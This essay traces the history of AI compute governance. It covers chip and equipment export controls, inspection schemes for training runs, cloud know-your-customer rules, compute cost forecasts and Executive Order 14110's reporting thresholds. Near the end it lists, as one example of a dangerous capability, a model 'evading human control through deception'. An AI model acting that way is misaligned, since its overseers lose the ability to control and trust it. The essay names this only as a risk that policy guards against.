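Researchers at the University of Maryland and the Strategic Trade Research Institute raised a deeper objection in June 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*, Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020) explained that export controls had traditionally started from a weapon. Experts identified the parts needed to build it, and governments listed those parts. With AI, officials were starting from a technology and then looking for the danger. Viski and colleagues thought that lists of controlled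 AI items would be ineffective in most situations, but that computing hardware might be a point of control if particular hardware proved to be closely associated with advanced AI.

CSET's market shares don't resolve this objection, because they show who can supply a chip but not what a buyer will do with it. Khan treated supply and use as separate questions. He wanted a strict ban on selling advanced equipment to Chinese fabs. He would have allowed most chip exports for peaceful commercial use, but not exports to the military, supercomputing centres or human-rights abusers. He also proposed that sellers report who bought AI chips and how many, so that officials could identify which users to restrict.

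The plan depended most on allies, because no American company made the most important lithography machines. The Dutch government had declined in 2019 to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. Persuading it to stop sales of immersion machines as well would be harder, because China provided 15% of ASML's revenue. The figure was 28% for Nikon and 29% for Applied Materials, an American company. Khan suggested compensating affected companies with research funding equal to their lost gross margin.

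If persuasion failed, the United States could use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to chips made abroad with American equipment or software. Washington had used an expanded version against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC had complied. Khan thought the rule should be a last resort because it imposed American law on friendly countries.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced the first large policy based on this reasoning, requiring licences to export to China certain advanced chips and equipment for making them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, the rules aimed to limit China's ability to buy or produce chips useful for AI. They let Chinese companies train models through cloud providers, the gap Khan had pointed out in January 2021.

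The allies announced their equipment controls later, Japan in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. The chip controls therefore came before the controls on immersion machines, the reverse of the order Flynn had recommended. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that ASML still sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, because the Dutch restrictions covered only particular Chinese companies.

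Export controls are much easier to enforce on chipmaking machines than on chips. Khan found no known case of anyone in China diverting chipmaking equipment to an unauthorised fab. The machines fill rooms and break easily, and the manufacturer's staff usually help install them. He worried instead that officials typically approved licence applications, and he wanted them to start from a presumption of refusal. Chips are small and numerous, and smugglers have moved them in large numbers. *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith's 2026 Senate testimony in favour of tighter controls, cites an estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of all the compute in China.

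### How far behind China's chipmakers are

In 2020 Khan forecast that a concerted effort by the United States and its allies could keep China from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. Lithography has gone roughly as he expected so far. ASML was still the world's only supplier of EUV machines in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. CSET measured the equipment market again that year and found that Chinese companies had gained eight percentage points of market share since 2019 in dry etching and eight in the machines that polish each layer flat, but that lithography remained a critical constraint.

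It is harder to say how much of this is due to export controls. Flynn had feared that controls on chips would speed up Chinese substitution. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the modern controls, and that its greatest progress came in sectors with no controls. That counts against the idea that controls drive Chinese progress, but governments tend to restrict the hardest technologies, where progress would have been slow anyway.

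The gap is clearest in output. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that convert chips into equivalents of Nvidia's B300. By that measure, Huawei is projected to produce between 62,000 and 160,000 in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, or about 1 to 2% as much computing capacity. Even if Huawei's output were three times as high as projected, it would be less than a tenth of the American figure.

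However, Chinese laboratories have more compute than Chinese factories can supply, because they use smuggled chips and rent others in data centres abroad. Renting remained open to them for years after Khan described it. The Biden administration restricted it in its final days, but Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that the Trump administration had undone the restriction and had not yet offered a replacement.

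## From controlling chips to measuring training runs

An export licence determines who may receive a chip, but not what the owner trains with it or who rents it by the hour. This problem became more pressing after the United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, because a developer needs the same hardware for a model that helps to find medicines as for one that helps criminals break into computers. A government that can act only on the sale of chips has to stop both or allow both. Between 2021 and 2024 several researchers looked for more precise controls, and much of their work focused on measuring the compute used in each training run.

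Analysts concentrated on training even though most of the harm a model might do comes later, when someone runs it. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 paper drew this work together, explain that anyone with a copy of a model can run it on relatively few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one large data centre, and it happens before any copies exist.

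### Monitoring from outside

The earliest of these proposals gave compute only a small role. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that governments track inflation and road traffic continuously but learn about AI by occasionally consulting experts. They wanted governments to employ people to measure AI systems and research continuously. One model for this work was a 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST, which tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that many worked better for some demographic groups than for others.

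Whittlestone and Clark listed compute alongside datasets, test results, research networks and funding. Officials could estimate the compute behind new results from published papers, as OpenAI had done in 2018. They would then know which laboratories could afford such experiments and whether public research grants were keeping up with the cost. Whittlestone and Clark also saw a direct relationship between the compute used to develop a language model and its potential for benefit or harm. A government that knew who was using a lot of compute would therefore have early warning of who was likely to produce a highly capable system. They cited scaling-laws research by Kaplan and colleagues as evidence, but that research measured error in predicting text rather than benefit or harm.

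The proposal needed hardly any new powers over companies. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they expected governments to examine what was commercially available, without privileged access to a company's internal information. This made the proposal easy to accept, but it relied on companies continuing to publish, and Sastry and colleagues point out that OpenAI was far more secretive about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further. It recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

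### How an inspector could check a training run

Companies can lie in the reports they are required to file, and foreign governments can lie about complying with a treaty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might catch them. (Chinchilla is the model DeepMind trained for its 2022 work on dividing compute between model size and data.) Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, drew on nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how the operator arranges them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks which they are producing. Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to verify that nobody had used a large number of AI chips for a forbidden training run. The rule could restrict the total compute, the kind of data, the finished model's test scores or some combination of these.

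His scheme begins with records on the chips. During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in software, would pause training and save a copy of those weights to the owner's storage. It would also keep a hash of the copy, a short code calculated from the data. If the owner later altered the copy, it would no longer match the hash. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when to expect a save could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

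An inspector can learn nothing from a fragment of a model's weights alone, so the developer would also have to prove where the fragment came from. Shavit called the necessary record a training transcript. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and complete copies of the model saved at intervals. To check it, the inspector chooses a few of these intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and sees whether the result is nearly the same. The inspector checks only a few because repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original. The checking would take place on a small cluster of chips that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection, so the developer would not have to reveal its secrets.

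The last part of the scheme tracks the supply of chips. Governments would monitor the few factories able to make advanced chips and keep a directory of who owned each one, updated after every resale. Inspectors could then choose serial numbers at random, ask to see those chips, and look for signs of tampering.

They would need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. If a fraction q of all chips took part in the run and hold a snapshot from it, then inspecting s chips at random will catch at least one with probability

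1 − (1 − q)^s

Shavit gave an example with ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of about 10^25 operations, completed in 30 days, would occupy roughly 1,300 of them. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips would have saved at least one during the run. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is therefore about 1 in 8,200. A 90% chance of detection would take about 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit guessed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the work would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

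Smaller runs are much harder to find, as his figures for a stock of H100s show.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Even at these figures, detection is guaranteed only for runs at least twice the permitted size. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit cannot prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped the run at that point.

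The number of inspectors needed therefore looks manageable. Shavit was less sure about the proof they would rely on, because nobody had a secure way to tell a genuine training transcript from a forged one. Researchers had developed "proof of learning" methods to settle disputes over who had trained a model, but others had already found ways to fool them. In Shavit's scenario, a cheating developer is also better equipped than a thief claiming someone else's model, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the training.

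He named other problems he could not solve. The same chips also run climate simulations and other scientific work, and no reliable test distinguishes these jobs from training. Until one exists, some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the owner let them monitor, and a determined cheat would use the others. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them. Scaling laws also could not reliably predict what a model would be able to do, so there was no principled way to choose the limit.

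The scheme needs the consent of those it inspects, and Shavit thought some would have reason to give it. If China could prove what its companies were training, the United States might be able to relax its chip controls, and American chipmakers could recover lost sales. He also thought developers would accept a 1% increase in the cost of training far more readily than a 20% increase.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

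Cloud companies already keep some of the records Shavit wanted, because they charge by the chip-hour. Renting chips from them was also a way around export controls, which Khan had described in 2021 and the 2022 rules left open. In May 2023 CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a series of posts that CNAS also published, mentioned a press report that at least one worrying Chinese customer had gained access to controlled chips by renting them. The press report did not show that the cloud company was outside China.

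CSET nevertheless advised against cutting off everyone in China, because it thought such a ban would be unworkable and possibly harmful under the existing rules. The second post considered the narrower option of barring American cloud companies from supporting Chinese military, security and intelligence users.

The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023 and asked for comments on cloud services. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* again opposed restricting what American cloud companies could sell to Chinese customers. The new rules applied to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, so they already covered the route that worried CSET most, Chinese cloud companies' data centres abroad. CSET added that the case for new controls depended partly on the scale of the problem. A government can hardly judge that scale without records of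 who is renting what computing power.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) appeared three days after the new chip controls and ten days before President Biden's executive order. In it, Janet Egan, then at Harvard, and Lennart Heim of GovAI proposed a detailed version of the kind of know-your-customer rule that Khan had suggested, modelled on the rules for banks.

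A cloud company would convert each customer's chip-hours into a total number of operations. It would receive a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of a set threshold, and would have to complete its checks before the customer went any further. It would verify the customer's registration, directors and owners, ask what the compute was for, and keep records. It would also report customers who fitted a high-risk description, such as those with unexplained funding or strong ties to a country of concern. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4. That would be about ten million H100-hours at the speed achieved by the chips that trained Grok 4, too large an order for a supplier to overlook. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below the threshold or well above it.

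Renting chips also gives a government more control than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which might push them towards Chinese chips or suppliers elsewhere. They wanted to require a licence only for sales above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign buyers. In December, Heim and Egan (2023) told the department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that cloud rules could be more flexible and precise than export controls on chips. In response to the same request for comments, CSET had advised against new cloud controls.

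Banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies, and antitrust law might prevent those companies from sharing information about their customers. Cloud companies can see which chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips connect, but privacy agreements and sometimes encryption keep them from seeing the code and data.

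Developers that train on their own chips are a larger gap, because no outside supplier can report on them. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to be able to cover these companies eventually, but left the details to further research. Requiring these developers to report directly is simpler.

Congress and successive administrations argued over cloud access for three more years. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports a bill to give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote use of controlled chips. In May 2026, Tan wrote in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Washington would eventually have to restrict cloud access in some way if it continued trying to keep China from frontier AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, the Commerce Department began in November to regulate computing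 rental through the chips, by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### Controls built into the chip

Some researchers proposed building the rules into the hardware, so that they would apply wherever the chip went. Sastry and colleagues describe several versions, including one that would let a chip exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of other chips but only slowly with any outside it. The owner could still do plenty of useful work, but could not efficiently combine thousands of chips to train a large model. The Commerce Department asked for technical ideas that would serve this purpose in its October 2023 chip rule.

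Another version would require a digital licence that a regulator would renew periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop without a valid one. A third would let a very large job begin only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as the locks on some nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person.

Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly speculative and their reliability unproven. A remote off switch would attract hackers, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down data centres. Shavit noted that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its protections, so he relied on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. But a government would most want remote control over chips in a hostile country, where it would have the least chance of inspecting them.

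### Four properties of compute

By early 2024 these proposals had a common name, compute governance. CNAS (2024) describes it as using compute to pursue policy goals, such as limiting misuse, helping domestic industry or competing with other countries. Sastry and colleagues make the most complete case for it in a paper published in February 2024. They argue that compute suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

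*Detectable* here means that large-scale AI work is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. But if developers learned to split a training run efficiently among many small sites, no single building would stand out.

Compute is *excludable*, so a cloud company can cut off a customer by closing its account. A chip doing one customer's work also cannot do another's at the same time. But whoever holds the chip decides who can use it. Once an American company has sold a chip to a foreign data centre, Washington can keep a Chinese customer from using it only if the data centre's owner cooperates or is subject to American law.

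Compute is *quantifiable*, and a cloud company's billing records already contain most of what it needs to calculate a customer's total. That total may not correspond to a single model, though. Egan and Heim estimated that experiments could bring a developer's total compute to two to four times that of its final training run, so a customer could cross a threshold even if no single model it trained did.

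The supply chain is *concentrated*, most clearly in EUV lithography, where ASML has a monopoly. It is less concentrated at older nodes. In 2023 Huawei began selling phones with a 7 nm chip made in China, which increased doubts about how long foreign suppliers would remain indispensable.

Only some of what makes compute governable is inherent in it. Chips will always take up space, use electricity, do a limited amount of work at once and be countable. But a country's ability to deny chips to a rival depends on the industry's present concentration. Detectability is partly physical, but it also depends on the fact that developers currently need to gather thousands of chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that much of the case for compute governance rests on "empirical factors that could change".

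A chip embargo works only while a few friendly countries control the supply. To have its own companies report their training runs, a government needs a way to count operations and the legal authority to demand the figures, and it would still have both if China made its own advanced chips.

Neither policy stops algorithmic progress, which steadily reduces the compute needed for any given ability. Sastry and colleagues expect the most advanced models to keep needing more compute, so a few large developers will reach new abilities first and others will follow later with less. On that view, compute controls can influence when and to whom a dangerous ability spreads, but probably cannot prevent its spread permanently. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the delay to prepare defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

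### What governments could do with it, and the dangers

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for compute. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building advanced AI and what they are doing. Reports from developers and cloud companies would help, as would an international register of AI chips. The second is allocation, or influencing who gets compute and for what. Governments already do this when they give researchers time on public supercomputers. A more drastic version is a compute reserve, in which governments would buy most of the newest chips and release them at a pace they thought safe. The third is enforcement, which includes the controls built into chips and cutting off compute to companies that break the rules. The nineteen co-authors offered these as illustrations and disagreed about which would be desirable.

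They were unusually thorough in warning about the risks of their own ideas. A regulator that collected reports from every leading laboratory would know a remarkable amount about the most advanced AI work, including details that only a few employees at each company knew. Spies would want this information, and officials might take it to their next employer. A leak could help other companies or countries catch up, which many supporters of compute controls hope to prevent.

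The risk to privacy depends mainly on how detailed the monitoring is. A count of chip-hours reveals little, but a record of the computations could expose personal data or trade secrets. Concentrated power is a harder problem because some proposals create it deliberately. A compute reserve would let a few officials set the pace of a technical field. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and warn that in the worst case an oppressive government could use such a body to monopolise AI.

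Their main safeguard is to leave ordinary computing alone. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. They would also use advance controls only for harms too great to compensate for afterwards, and let companies challenge decisions in court.

A threshold on training compute fits this approach because very few organisations can afford to reach it. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations, the threshold in the executive order, would cost at least $100 million. But the calculation in their footnote is for a run the size of GPT-4, a fifth as large, so their assumptions imply about $520 million. Either price would exclude university laboratories and almost all start-ups. As chips become cheaper and training runs larger, a fixed threshold will gradually cover more developers, including some whose models are no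 longer near the frontier. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year.

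## Think-tank studies that questioned how much compute matters

The case for governing compute assumes that leading developers will keep needing far more of it than anyone else can get. That could stop being true if larger training runs became unaffordable or if better methods needed less compute. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at CSET and CNAS, two of the think tanks that had done most to draw attention to compute, examined both possibilities by projecting the cost of future training runs and asking AI researchers what was holding back their work.

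### A trend that could not last

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out when that pace would become impossible. They started with the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at the chips' advertised top speed. GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train at that price. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million more likely, since chips rarely run at full speed, but they used the lower price to avoid exaggerating the problem.

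By the end of 2021 the trend pointed to a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million. If prices stayed the same, the cost m months later would be

cost ≈ $450 million × 2^(m / 3.4)

On this curve, the largest training run costs as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), by October 2022, and as much as the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost of the largest run would still double about every four months, which would delay the second date only until May 2027.

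The supply of chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that cloud data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and that each chip lasted three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need all of those chips for three years. They acknowledged that 35 million was probably much too high, but with growth this fast, a tenfold error moves the date by only about a year.

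The last obstacle was engineering. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, and engineers had to spread each copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model announced in October 2021, across 280 chips. Chips that share a model must keep passing results to one another. Lohn and Musser thought managing this traffic was arguably the main barrier to larger models.

"AI and Compute", a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that the rapid growth in compute used to train the largest AI models would break down within two to three years, if it had not already. It expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, with better algorithms and task-specific models supplying more of the progress. It therefore advised the government to concentrate on educating and attracting talented researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on compute.

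They were right that the trend would not continue. If it had, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, some 900 times as much as Grok 4. Instead, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Yet according to Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which is based on Epoch AI's data, the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023.

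Developers also got further past the limits on chips and engineering than Lohn and Musser's advice implied. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. A run the size of Grok 4 would take it little more than a month.

The limits may still matter later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that a company can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre and two to three years to build the largest sites. The paper also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. If developers stop lengthening training runs, growth could slow after 2027.

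### What researchers said they lacked

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Musser, Lohn and three colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States. CSET published the results in April 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues later described the method and results in a conference paper, *Resource Democratization* (2024).

The team collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, and for another 3,894 people working in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a combined response rate of about 1.7%. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

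Ninety percent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the previous five years, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. About half said they would first hire people if the budget of their current project doubled, while only about a fifth would first buy more or better compute.

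Survey respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. A shortage of compute more often led them to revise a project, which 76% had done at least sometimes.

Of the researchers surveyed, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. The share who strongly agreed about better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%. Researchers may have an interest in favoring algorithms, since inventing them is their job. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race* notes that CSET warned of such self-interest.

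The differences between academia and industry were smaller than the team had expected. Academics reported spending much less money on compute but using about the same number of chip-hours on their most compute-intensive project. An hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, so this does not prove that they had equal computing power. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the future. In both groups, the researchers who already used the most compute were the most worried.

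The low response rate is a weakness. At a CSET webinar on the survey in May 2023, Musser said that many of the addresses were probably out of use and that the number of responses mattered much more than the rate. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not help if the people who answered differ from those who did not. Musser also said that respondents came about equally from universities of high, middle and low rank, but the figures Gelles and colleagues give for this count the email domains of everyone invited, so they do not show who replied. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* reports that adding 47 responses gathered through professional networks did not change the core results, which is slightly more reassuring.

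Even with a perfect sample of AI researchers, the survey would provide little information about the few largest training runs. Its top category for compute was more than 500,000 chip-hours, and so few people chose it that the team merged it with the category below for part of the analysis. Training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours. A survey also gives every researcher equal weight, even though a threshold of 10^26 operations concerns only a handful of companies. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute constrains progress on large general-purpose models, but say that this affects a small minority of researchers.

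The size of that minority matters a great deal to a government deciding how to support AI research as a whole, because free computing time would mostly benefit people who already use a lot of it and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. But a government worried about the most powerful models is concerned only with the minority. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, Musser observed that language models made up about 75% of the latest 25 "notable" models with known compute, and called a few of them "important but anomalous". The 2023 order would soon single out those anomalous models.

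Tim Hwang, whose 2018 paper had made an early case for controlling hardware, moderated the webinar and put a similar objection to Musser. He suggested that language models were the biggest breakthrough in AI, so perhaps policy should concentrate on them. Musser replied that governments do not usually decide in advance which basic research will prove valuable. That is a good argument about research grants but has little bearing on export controls or reporting rules. Musser was more persuasive on the politics. He had told people involved in policymaking to pay more attention to talent, especially immigration, and some had answered, "I can't tell my boss that". He feared that compute had become an excuse to avoid a harder subject.

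### More expensive models, cheaper abilities

Paul Scharre of CNAS returned to forecasting in March 2024, five months after the executive order. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, took GPT-4 as his starting point, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of $50 million for the final training run in 2022. He assumed that training compute for the largest models would double every 7.0 months and that the compute a dollar could buy would double every 25.2 months. The difference between those rates gives the growth in cost:

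1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7

so the cost of the largest run doubles every 9.7 months. Epoch AI later estimated the costs of 45 frontier models and found growth of 2.4 times a year, which is almost the same rate.

If these trends continued, a leading model would cost $3.6 billion to train in 2027 and $50 billion in 2030. Scharre stressed that this was not a prediction, and he also calculated a scenario in which spending and hardware improvements gradually slow. In that scenario, the 2030 model costs $4.3 billion and uses about 900 times as much compute as GPT-4. Either way, large companies could reach roughly a thousand times GPT-4's compute with their own money.

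Two years of results are now available to compare with his unslowed projection.

| Year | Projected training compute (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Projected cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.4 × 10^26 | about 5 × 10^26 | $650 million | $490 million |
| 2026 | 2.4 × 10^27 | about 5 × 10^26 | $1.5 billion | hundreds of millions of dollars |

The compute projections are calculated from Scharre's starting point and doubling time, and the cost projections are his own, in 2022 dollars. The outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates, with the 2026 cost taken from Poleg's chart. The projection was close for 2025 but about five times too high on compute for 2026, unless a company has completed a much larger training run without revealing it. The slower version, in which costs reach $1.2 billion in 2027, looks more realistic at present. Scharre's starting point and the later figures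 both come from Epoch AI's data, so any systematic error in its estimates could affect both the projections and the outcomes.

Scharre's other main finding was that any given level of ability becomes cheaper while the best models become more expensive. The cost of a given level falls because hardware improves and developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months for language models, which together with better chips would cut the cost of matching GPT-4 from $50 million in 2022 to $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

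Nobody has tested that last figure directly, but there is other evidence of falling costs. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although running costs can fall for reasons unrelated to training. Training on GPT-4's scale has also spread beyond the famous laboratories. Epoch AI lists a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's total.

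By the same reasoning, export controls have a limited effect. Scharre estimated that by 2027 a developer confined to older chips would pay about ten times as much to train a given model, if the controls worked perfectly. At the rate of algorithmic progress he used, better algorithms would offset that tenfold cost in about 28 months. This fits his conclusion that such developers would be two to three years behind.

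Some of his longer examples are too optimistic about how fast these developers would catch up. He says better algorithms alone would cut the cost of matching a 2026 frontier model from more than $10 billion to about $50 million by 2030, but his own rate gives about $190 million. The lower figure requires the hardware improvements that the developers are supposed to lack.

### How steadily algorithms improve

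Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by finding how much less compute a later method needs to match an earlier result. The estimates vary widely. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, whom Scharre cites, found that the compute needed for one image-recognition task fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. A later study of the same task found a doubling every nine months. In reinforcement learning, estimated doubling times range from 4 to 24 months. Even for language models, the estimated doubling time of 8.4 months has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months.

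*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one of the newer efforts, attempts a direct measurement by comparing models of equal ability that used different amounts of compute. It also shows how easily the method can go wrong. Carelessly extrapolating a fivefold saving in compute from a single month could produce an apparent improvement of 5^12 times a year.

A smooth doubling time may also misrepresent how progress happens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that efficiency in language models rose 22,000-fold in a decade, or doubled about every 8.3 months. At the scale of leading models in 2023, 72% of the gain the paper measured, in logarithmic terms, came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. For very small training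 runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold.

Regulators have no interest in runs that small, but the dependence on a few large advances matters to them. Efficiency might barely change for several years and then jump, so an official who had planned around a steady 8.4 months would overestimate progress in the flat years and underestimate it during the jump.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

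Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in early 2024 had some ability that worried the government. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every D months, the compute needed to reproduce that ability m months later is

10^26 / 2^(m / D)

The table applies this formula to Scharre's central estimate and to both ends of its confidence interval.

| Early in | Doubling every 13 months | Every 8.4 months | Every 5.3 months |
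|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 2028 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^23 |

On the central estimate, a developer in 2028 could match the 2024 model with about a fiftieth of the compute and would not have to report anything. Scharre rounds this to a hundredfold reduction and puts the cost at less than $1 million, compared with $155 million in 2024. At the fastest rate, the developer would need less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

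A run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would also become cheaper, but more slowly, because its cost would fall only with the price of compute. Scharre expected it to fall from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029. Grok 4's estimated cost implies about $98 million for such a run in mid-2025, consistent with his projection. Models trained with that much compute would steadily become more capable.

How the threshold should change depends on what the government wants to know. Scharre thought that if models trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 turned out to be dangerous, the threshold might have to fall as algorithms improved. It would then cover many more developers, including some officials had never heard of. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which count only notable models. If officials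 wanted to hear only about the most advanced models, the threshold would have to rise instead.

Scharre also gave a reason to leave the threshold unchanged. He expected frontier models to reach 10^28 FLOP by the late 2020s, and expected it to take about five more years before anyone could match them with 10^26. A fixed threshold would therefore still cover developers catching up with those far more powerful models until at least the early 2030s. This argument holds only if dangerous abilities first appear in models well above the threshold. Unreported training runs could reproduce any that had already appeared at 10^26 FLOP in 2024 long before the early 2030s.

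## The reporting thresholds in Executive Order 14110

Most of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, instructed government agencies, for example to write guidelines on testing AI or to study how it might help someone make a biological weapon. Section 4.2 also affected private companies, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models and owners of the largest computing clusters.

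The order required companies to file reports, but they did not need a licence to train a model. Nothing in section 4.2 let Commerce stop a training run or block a release, even if the reported test results were alarming.

### Which models and clusters counted

The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts without labelled examples. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

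The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from accessing them. That seems sensible, since someone who stole the model might be able to remove the safeguards.

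Before training a model, a developer can count its parameters but cannot know whether it will help a novice make nerve gas. The order therefore used a count of operations as the threshold until Commerce set its own technical conditions.

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | more than 10^26 operations in training | none |
| Model trained primarily on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training | none |
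| Computing cluster | theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI | machines in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second |

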